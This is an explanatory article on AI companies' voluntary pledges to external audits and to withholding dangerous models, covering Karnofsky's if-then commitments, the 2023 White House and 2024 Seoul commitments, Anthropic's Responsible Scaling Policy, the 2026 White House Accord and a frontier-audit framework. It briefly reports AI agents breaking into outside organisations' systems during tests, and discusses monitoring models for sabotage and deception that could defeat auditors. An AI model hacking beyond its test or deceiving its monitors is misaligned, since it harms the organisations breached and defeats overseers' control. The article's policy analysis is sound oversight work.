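# Voluntary commitments by AI companies to external audits and to withholding dangerous systems

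## What is the idea, and where did it come from?

Since 2018, companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have made public promises about systems that do not exist yet. A company may promise to let outsiders examine its systems for danger. It may also promise to withhold any that prove too dangerous to release. These promises are voluntary, since no law required them and a company can usually withdraw them.

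In *Racing through a minefield*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) gave an early account of what such promises might achieve, treating them as a stage on the way to regulation and treaties. At the time, he helped run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. He later worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to define the kind of company policy that now contains these promises. His wife is president of Anthropic, one of the companies that have made them. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he wrote that in the long run nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

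### The vocabulary

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A company deploys a model externally when customers use it through an app or build it into their own software, and internally when its own staff use it, for example to write code or help with research. A company that promises only not to release a dangerous model can still use it internally.

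An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, for example whether it can find a security hole in a piece of software. An audit is broader. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes auditing as a structured process for judging whether an organisation's conduct is consistent with the relevant principles, regulations or norms. In an external audit, an outside party does the judging and may examine the model itself or the company's safeguards and procedures. If an evaluator reported that the model failed to find the security hole, an auditor would also want to know whether the company chose a fair test and did what it had said it would do with the result.

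A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a company has promised to take some measure. Together, the threshold and the measure form an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or even development until they are.

Karnofsky's worked example in the Carnegie primer concerns weapons of mass destruction. His threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and says a "substantial" chance might mean more than 10 percent. Once a model reaches this threshold, the company may deploy it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice.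 It must also keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A company that cannot do this should not deploy or even store the model.

The hard part is knowing when a model has reached the threshold. The decisive experiment would give novices the model and some equipment and count how many produced a weapon, but it is too dangerous to run. Researchers can approximate it by having volunteers do laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. When Karnofsky wrote his primer, most evaluators simply asked the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering questions is much easier than guiding someone through the real work, so a poor score is reassuring, but a good score is only weak evidence that the model is dangerous. A model may also look weaker than it is because the testers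 prompted it badly, or stronger because it memorised similar questions in training. Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer by requiring the safeguards when evaluations suggest that the model is near the threshold, before anyone is sure that it has reached it. He doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely.

### Karnofsky's scenario

*Racing through a minefield* predates the first company policies of this type, which appeared in late 2023. Its subject is a company that may be about to build extremely powerful AI and cannot be sure the AI is safe. If the company hurries, it could cause a global catastrophe. If it waits, someone less careful may get there first. Karnofsky compares this to a race across a minefield in which one mine is large enough to endanger every runner. His hope is that the cautious developers and governments will between them be strong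 enough to contain the incautious ones, and for that they need some way to notice dangerous projects and stop them. He sketches how such a system might grow:

1. Researchers develop a reasonable set of tests for whether an AI system might be dangerous.
2. The leading AI companies commit not to build or deploy a system that is dangerous according to such a test.
3. New AI companies feel a soft pressure to do the same, because a refusal would put off potential employees and investors.
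4. Governments write similar principles into regulation and, eventually, into enforceable treaties.
5. Governments watch for dangerous projects, at home through regulation and abroad perhaps through intelligence work of the sort the United States uses to look for secret nuclear programmes. They stop what they find, by means that could run from sanctions to cyberwarfare or military attack.

In a real emergency, Karnofsky's main hope is the last step. The companies' promises come much earlier, and on this account they need to hold only until governments copy them.

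It therefore matters how firmly a promise binds in the meantime. Karnofsky says that once a company has committed not to build something, it is hard for people there to build it even if some of them would like to. He gives Google's pledge on weapons as an example but does not argue the point. Presumably, staff, customers and the press would notice.

On 7 June 2018, Google pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people. It did not rule out other military work, including cybersecurity, training and recruitment. The pledge followed months of dispute about Project Maven, for which Google had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees had signed a petition against the work and that dozens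 had resigned.

The pledge is only a partial precedent for step two. Google had ruled out a purpose, and a company can tell that it is designing a weapon without an evaluation. But a company that promises to hold back dangerous models must first find out whether a given model is dangerous, and people can disagree in good faith about the finding. Google removed the pledge in February 2025, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The pledge had stood for more than six years, so its removal shows that a company can go back on such a promise, but not that Karnofsky was wrong to call going back hard.

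### Earlier roots

Two documents from before 2022 contained parts of the idea. One was OpenAI's Charter, a statement of the company's principles, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI wrote that it feared a race in the late stages of AGI development, with no time for safety precautions. It would therefore stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

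This resembles an if-then commitment with an unusual condition. It depends on a rival's progress, while later commitments depended on how dangerous the company's own model was. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the condition was met, since it named no outsider to decide whether a rival was safety-conscious or close to success. OpenAI also insisted in the Charter that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence, which is in tension with its offer to step aside.

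OpenAI went on citing the clause for some years. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists it among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. Then Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, published a new list of principles for the company in *Our principles* and left the clause out. The closest he comes to it is saying that he expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that the company will no longer step aside. That is the natural reading, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is not clear whether OpenAI regards itself as bound by the clause. Altman also promised in *Our principles* to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change,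 but he did not mention this change.

The idea also comes from a 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop in April 2019. Its 59 authors came from companies, universities and research institutes, and included Elizabeth Barnes, then at OpenAI, who later founded METR. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethical principles, but Brundage and colleagues thought that principles alone were a weak basis for trust, because outsiders could hardly tell whether a company acted on them. They pointed out that air passengers trust the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround air travel, rather than a manufacturer's publicity about safety.

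"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" called on AI developers to make verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true people can assess with evidence and arguments. "We tested this model for these three abilities before release, and here are the results" would qualify, but "We take safety seriously" would not. Companies have fair reasons to keep some of the evidence secret, such as trade secrets, personal data and the risk of misuse, so the report recommended giving third-party auditors privileged and secure access to it so that they could judge whether the company's claims were accurate. The auditor might be a private expert organisation or a public body with the power to impose penalties.

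"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommended that a coalition create a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits of AI systems, since nobody had yet established best practice for them and they would need funding. The paper treated private auditing as a complement to government regulation, not a replacement. It did not propose that companies promise to hold models back.

### Why promise in advance?

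Without such commitments, a company would decide whether to release each model only after finishing it. By then it has paid for the training, customers are waiting, and it has some idea of what its rivals will launch and when. It can also estimate how much each week of delay would cost. Karnofsky remarks in the minefield essay that a company in this position will find it easy to conclude that its own systems are safer than other people's and that it should go ahead.

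When the company makes its promise some years earlier, it knows none of those figures. It doesn't know whether the first model to cross a threshold will be a great commercial success, or whether it will be ahead of its rivals at the time, so it is freer to ask what rule would be sensible. Karnofsky notes in his Carnegie Endowment primer that people who disagree about the danger can also agree on the rule. Those who expect dangerous models soon will expect the safeguards soon, while those who think the danger is remote will expect the company to spend little beyond the cost of running evaluations.

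But not knowing when dangerous models will arrive also makes it easy to promise to withhold them. A company that believes they are ten years away gives up almost nothing by making that promise. If they arrive in three, the company learns only then how much it has to give up, and outsiders can't know whether it would have promised had it known earlier.

Unlike a decision made on release day, a promise made in advance also lets other people plan. Managers inside the company can estimate when a model will reach a threshold and hire the security staff they will need by then. Anthropic said that several of its teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. Legislators can see how a rule might work in practice before they write one. A rival that wants to move carefully has some reason to think it will not be alone, provided it can check that the promise is being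 kept. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to be able to find out, among other things, whether their competitors would follow best practice or cut corners.

Plans made this early will often be wrong. Karnofsky warned that many of the evaluations and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. So a company will sometimes have honest reasons to rewrite its promise, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether it is correcting a mistake or backing away from its commitment.

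### Two promises that can come apart

Submitting to audits and withholding systems that fail them are separate commitments, and a company can make either one alone. Google's weapons pledge was a promise to withhold, without an audit. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not specify how anyone would hold the company to it, beyond making the principles public, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. OpenAI made the other kind of commitment in November 2026, when it announced that it was bringing in outside researchers, including teams from METR and Apollo Research, which both evaluate AI models. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* does not mention an accompanying promise to hold back a model that those researchers judge dangerous.

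An audit without a promise to withhold still has some use, because a bad report could embarrass the company or prompt a government to act, but the company still decides whether to release the system. With a promise to withhold and no audit, the company alone decides whether the condition for withholding has been met. That is a weak arrangement if the company is as likely to judge its own systems too favorably as Karnofsky supposes. His 2022 scenario did not specify who would run the tests. By 2024 he was saying that the long-run success of if-then commitments would probably depend on whether qualified external auditors emerge and whether regulation backs the commitments.

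Companies can also differ in what they promise to withhold. Karnofsky wrote of a commitment not to "build or deploy" a dangerous system, which covers development as well as release. In September 2026 Altman said that the safety policies of earlier years had focused mainly on deploying finished models and less on development, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He said OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe to carry out, before any major training run that it expects to meaningfully raise a model's capabilities.

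Late in 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they advance past each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. This if-then commitment would apply during development, whether or not a company planned to release the model. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a statistic for how well a model predicts text. They wanted the whole industry to use the same thresholds so that developers that put safety first would not fall behind those that did not.

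## What have AI companies promised so far?

Altman and Brockman's scheme is only a proposal. Companies' actual promises are in a handful of documents. Governments negotiated some of these with groups of companies, and individual companies wrote others. Much depends on how the documents word details such as who judges a model's risk and what a company must do after a bad result. The most important detail is whether a bad report from an outsider would ever oblige a company to withhold a model.

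### The White House commitments of July 2023

In July 2023, several AI companies agreed with the Biden administration on eight voluntary commitments, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The first is to conduct internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system or try to make it do something harmful. This testing would involve independent experts and cover every major public release of a new model within scope. Testers would pay special attention to whether a model makes it easier to build biological, chemical or radiological weapons or break into computers, whether it can control physical equipment or copy itself, and whether it poses societal risks such as bias.

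The commitments apply only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The companies therefore made no commitment to outside testing of the products they were already selling. This exemption matters less every year, since any leading model of 2026 is far ahead of GPT-4. The word "overall" leaves a more lasting gap. A model that is excellent at designing proteins but poor at everything else could be dangerous without being more powerful overall than GPT-4, and on a literal reading the commitments would not require its developer to have it tested.

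In its introduction to the commitments, the White House wrote that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before releasing them to the public. But none of the eight commitments specifies what a company must do with a model that does badly in red-teaming. The sixth comes closest, requiring companies to publish a report on each significant new release, including the results of adversarial tests of the model's "fitness for deployment". Since the report covers a model that the company is releasing, this commitment requires the company to disclose problems but not to withhold the model. It also doesn't apply to models that a company uses only internally.

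The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called the commitments only a first step towards binding rules. Karnofsky had given such promises a similar role in his scenario. The companies agreed on no procedure for amending or leaving the commitments.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Ten months later, sixteen companies made a promise that does include withholding dangerous systems. The British and South Korean governments announced it at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as companies outside the United States, such as Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, contains the full text.

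Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, to explain how it chose those thresholds, and to give examples of situations that would cross them. It would develop and deploy a model further only if it judged that the risk left after its safeguards would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguards could achieve that, the company would, in the words of the UK government's press release, "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

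This is the strongest promise to withhold dangerous systems that AI companies have made as a group. It is a full if-then commitment that covers development as well as release.

Each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that they should define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They also agreed that their risk assessments should consider the results of outside evaluations, again "as appropriate". Suppose a company trains a filter to stop its model from answering questions about pathogens, and an outside team gets past the filter in an afternoon. The company should consider that result, but it can release the model without breaking its commitments if it concludes that the team was unusually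 skilled and that the remaining risk is tolerable.

The last of the eight numbered commitments is weaker still on this point. Companies promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models, their frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks. A company could satisfy this by explaining that outsiders take no part. Elsewhere, the companies affirm external red-teaming as a current best practice and commit to following it, so a signatory would struggle to justify allowing no outside testing at all. They did not agree on how much testing to require or who should do it.

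The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided that they do so openly and give reasons. That right covers all eight numbered commitments, including the promise not to deploy a dangerous model. A company that dropped that promise could argue that its approach had evolved.

### What a company's own framework adds

The Seoul signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic had published the first edition of its framework in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. The current edition, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. The 21-page document shows how one company has filled in the details of a general promise.

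Anthropic defines four thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. This is much like Karnofsky's tripwire.
- A model could stand in for one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to develop a new weapon, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.
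- People rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and deceit, so that the systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is automating the research.

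The last and most elaborate threshold is a dramatic acceleration in progress. Anthropic would consider it met if it saw or expected progress at twice the normal rate and could plausibly attribute much of that to automation. Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined effect is a ninefold gain, so two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research enormously but something else slowed it down, leaving the overall rate unchanged. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

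For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. For the first, it plans to keep safeguards at least as good as its existing ones, including automated filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and it expects to meet its own recommendation. For the second, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced teams would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises less than this. It undertakes to apply safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It writes that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

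#### When Anthropic promises to delay

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with promises that depend on its competitors. The new promises cover models that cross the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic calls "highly capable".

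If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon, can make a strong safety argument. That delay would last until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay development or deployment.

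Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply if a careless competitor were close behind, because Anthropic would no longer have a clear lead and could not claim that every competitor was being careful. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases its promises do not cover, but that is too vague for outsiders to hold it to. A careless rival close behind is a realistic possibility, and it is the one Karnofsky worried about in his minefield essay.

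#### When outsiders review Anthropic's work

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that describes the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment should go ahead. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, they must get explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors.

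Anthropic says that it is working towards regular external review of its Risk Reports and regards the practice as an experiment. It has firmly committed to a full external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, using a threshold that it has found hard to define, and its officers, the board or the trust decide whether the cuts are that serious. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand a review at any time, which makes the arrangement less dependent on management. The trust must also approve the choice of reviewer.

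When an external review takes place, Anthropic must give the reviewer its report with almost nothing removed, apart from what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. The reviewer examines the quality of the reasoning, states any disagreements, recommends ways to reduce the risk and judges whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. Anthropic asks the reviewer to write a public report. It may stop the reviewer from revealing confidential information, but not from criticising the company.

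The timing limits what external review can achieve. A Risk Report covers models that customers are already using, plus some that Anthropic uses internally, so a reviewer will often be commenting on a release that has already happened. The chief executive usually approves the report before the board sees it. The reviewer receives it within a week of its going to the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days after that, so the public might read an outsider's objections more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing the external review before the board's, and it usually seeks informal comments from trusted outsiders while drafting the report. But it does not promise to wait for the formal review or to act on it.

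Anthropic also commissions an outside check, about once a year, of whether it has followed the main procedures in the policy. This is an audit in the fuller sense that Brundage and colleagues had in mind. It doesn't assess whether the decisions were right, so a company could evaluate a dangerous model as the procedures require, release it, and still pass.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to Anthropic's policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. It made four revisions between February and July 2026. One in April increased outside scrutiny by strengthening the trust. But in July Anthropic reduced the number of employees entitled to an unredacted Risk Report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, explaining that some of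 the material had become too sensitive to share widely.

### Early access for the US government

Some companies have also agreed to let the American government examine their models. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give it access to their models before releasing them publicly (Claims Journal, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements and had renegotiated them. The government wants to assess what the models can do and help make them more secure.

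In June, President Trump ordered a broader voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Leading companies met officials at the White House on 4 August to end the confusion about the rules. But Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the government was not publishing the resulting text, so outsiders could not tell what a company had agreed to do if the government disliked what it found. A promise that outsiders cannot read does little for public trust, even if it works well between the parties.

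### The pledges of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball credits that hack with starting the latest push for safety. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported.

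*We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company, with access to its staff, models and records. Anthropic committed to admitting them whether or not other companies did, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. In November OpenAI announced the arrival of researchers from METR and Apollo Research, which appears to be the first result of Altman's pledge.

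The promise to embed evaluators inside companies differs from earlier ones. The red-teamers promised in 2023 were to test a finished model around the time of its release, and Anthropic's external reviewers read a report written by the company. Someone who works inside the company can see a problem while the staff are still arguing about it, and can notice if a worrying result is left out of the report. An embedded evaluator could therefore learn much more than a visiting one. But the promise covers only access, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's other commitments still determine what the companies do with a finding.

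### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page document titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* gives nearly all the accord's wording.

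The companies agreed to four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Alignment here means roughly whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or get into technical systems in unintended ways.
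2. An internal team makes sure that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

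For most of the dangers in the first layer, a company promises only to monitor its models, but it does promise that they will not hack. The stronger wording on hacking is probably a response to the summer's break-ins.

The third layer is the first joint promise of an external audit, as distinct from external tests. The audit would check only whether a company's safeguards work "as intended". Suppose a company's monitoring correctly finds that a new model can help someone make a nerve agent. The auditor can approve the monitoring regardless of what the company then does about the model. A company could also pass with weak controls if they did the little it intended. The companies would need a common standard to prevent that. They have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, though Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

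The agreement also has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent, how the testing should work or whether anyone must publish the results, according to the National Law Review. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor. Each company chooses its own, which raises a question about independence. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and no federal agency supervises compliance.

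Some of these gaps are natural in a one-page document that six companies had to accept, and Zuckerberg told reporters that it was a start. The signatories wrote that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into laws or regulations, but that each of them is committed to carrying out the steps whether or not the law requires it. This commitment rules out the excuse that a company was waiting for legislation. It is also less conditional than Anthropic's own policy, since no signatory made its audit depend on what rivals do.

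### The dates set in December

The Accord had no deadlines. On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories to set some. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns. According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the Accord.

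These are the first promises of external audit with a date that anyone can check. On 1 January, anyone should be able to ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, although the companies have not promised to publish the name. The deadline for the board committees is less strict, because a company that aims to hold a meeting but fails to do so has arguably kept its promise.

The order of the dates is a little odd. The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what the controls should achieve. The board committees could meet on the day the standards are due. They could check that the company has hired an auditor and formed a team, but they would probably have no audit findings to discuss. The White House announced no date for the first audit report. A charitable explanation is that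 the companies want the auditors to help write the standards. That would be sensible if the auditors know more about testing than the boards do, but they would later be auditing against rules they helped write.

### Would a failed audit stop a release?

The table sets out the joint commitments and Anthropic's policy side by side.

| Commitment | Who tests | Against what threshold | What follows a failure | Who decides | How the text can change |
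|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | The company and outside red-teamers | None; a list of dangers to examine | The company reports the results if it releases the model | The company | No procedure; meant to last until regulation replaces it |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The company, which considers outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Thresholds of intolerable risk that each company sets | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | The company | Companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons |
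| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | The company; outsiders review some Risk Reports | Four thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated research | A critical review becomes public; delay depends on Anthropic's lead or its rivals' precautions | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and the trust | The board approves changes after consulting the trust; Anthropic publishes them by the day they take effect |
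| White House Accord, September 2026 | An internal team and an external auditor | Whether the controls work "as intended" | The board committee ensures that the company fixes the problem | The company and its board committee | No procedure; signatories meet regularly to develop standards |

None of these joint texts bars a company from releasing a system that fails an external audit. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have their own frameworks, and any of them could adopt a stricter rule there.

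The fourth layer of the Accord comes closest to such a bar. It requires a board committee to ensure that the company fixes any serious fault an auditor finds. The committee might reasonably insist that the company hold the model back until the fault is fixed, and a chief executive would find it awkward to overrule it. But the signatories set no deadline for repairs and did not agree to stop using or selling a model in the meantime. A committee could therefore accept a promise to fix the fault in the next version and still claim to have complied. As the National Law Review remarks, the Accord does not prescribe what the committee must do when an auditor identifies a serious problem.

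Five of the six companies in the Accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) were also among the original sixteen at Seoul. They have therefore promised both to withhold dangerous models and to hire outside auditors, but they did not connect the two promises. If an auditor reported that a company's safeguard against biological misuse does not work, this would be strong evidence that the residual risk is above the Seoul threshold. The company would still judge this itself, and it could conclude for other reasons that the risk was below the threshold.

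Companies could link their commitments to external audits with their commitments to withhold dangerous systems by adding a promise, such as not deploying a model while an auditor's serious finding remains unresolved. A company might reasonably hesitate to sign this, because auditors make mistakes and a single mistaken finding could delay a product for months. The companies would also have to agree on what counts as a serious finding, and so far they have no shared definition of a failed audit.

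## How does an external audit work, and what would failing one mean?

Failing an audit means different things depending on what the auditor examined. The main possibilities are what a model can do and tends to do, whether the safeguards around it work, and whether the company has followed its own safety framework.

Auditors can reach different but correct findings about the same company, depending on what they examine. Suppose a company's model can explain how to make a biological weapon, and the company has added filters to stop customers from getting that advice. An auditor who tests the model without the filters will find a dangerous capability. Another who tests the product with its filters on may find that customers can get almost no help with making a weapon. A third who reads the company's records may find that it released the product two days before finishing an evaluation that its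 framework requires.

The companies' promises differ in what an auditor would examine. The White House Accord calls for an audit of safeguards, while Anthropic's yearly outside check covers compliance. An auditor would have to study both the model and its safeguards to determine whether a company had crossed its Seoul threshold.

### One audit, step by step

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how such audits should work. Miles Brundage was also the first author of the 2020 report that called for research into auditing. Several of his new co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they are hardly neutral about whether companies need more assessment. However, the paper is open about how little a cheap audit can establish.

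For example, a company might claim that someone with an ordinary science degree could not get significant help with a biological weapon from its new model.

**Scope and criteria.** The company and the auditor first agree on what the auditor will examine and what would count as sufficient evidence. If the scope is too narrow, the auditor's report can be true and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues give several examples. The auditor may examine the main product while the company's own researchers use a version with fewer restrictions. The company may loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may help with them when it is part of software that carries out long tasks. The filters may work, but the company may guard the model's weights so poorly that a thief could steal them and run the model without filters.

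Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to consider the whole company, even when they examine only one part of it closely. They also want auditors to write down their questions, measures and success criteria before seeing any results. For now, the auditor of our imaginary company would have to devise many of these criteria, because the field has no generally accepted set that is detailed enough.

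With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model requests and read its answers, much as a customer would. This is enough to test the filters, but it shows little about what would happen if they failed. To test that, the auditor needs a version of the model without safeguards. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's weights and internal activity, and may also retrain the model to check for abilities that ordinary questioning did not bring out. Gray-box access is somewhere between the two.

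To find out how the company makes decisions, the auditor needs to interview staff and read incident reports, meeting notes and release records. Because some of this material is extremely sensitive, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, as outsiders already do when one company considers buying another. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should count the refusal against the company.

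Our auditor asks the unprotected model biology questions from a private collection. The company must agree not to view, keep or train on these questions, because its next model might otherwise learn the answers. Specialists then try to get past the filters on the finished product. The auditor also repeats some of the company's own evaluations to see whether the company ran them as described, and checks that the model being tested is the one customers will use.

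**Judgement.** Suppose the unprotected model answers most of the questions well, and the filters stop every attack except one, which took an expert nine hours. The auditor then has to decide whether the filters are good enough. More testing won't settle this, because the answer depends on who the likely attackers are, how quickly the company would notice them, and how much risk the criteria allow.

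The company sees a draft of the audit report and can correct factual errors or supply missing evidence, and the auditor records any objections the company raises. The final report should state the audit's scope, anything the auditor left out and why, its conclusions and the reasons for them, and how much confidence readers should have in those conclusions. Board members and executives receive the full text, while the public may get a shorter version. The conclusions should lapse if the company materially changes the model or its safeguards.

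The company can also fix problems before the auditor publishes. This is desirable, since the audit is meant to make the model safer, but it means an audit could uncover a serious fault and still end in a favourable public report. Unless the auditor describes the fault and how it was fixed, outsiders will not know that the company would have failed before the repair.

### How much confidence an audit can give

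Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, some with filters off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
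| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access; safety documents; decision records; interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
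| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, including hardware, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

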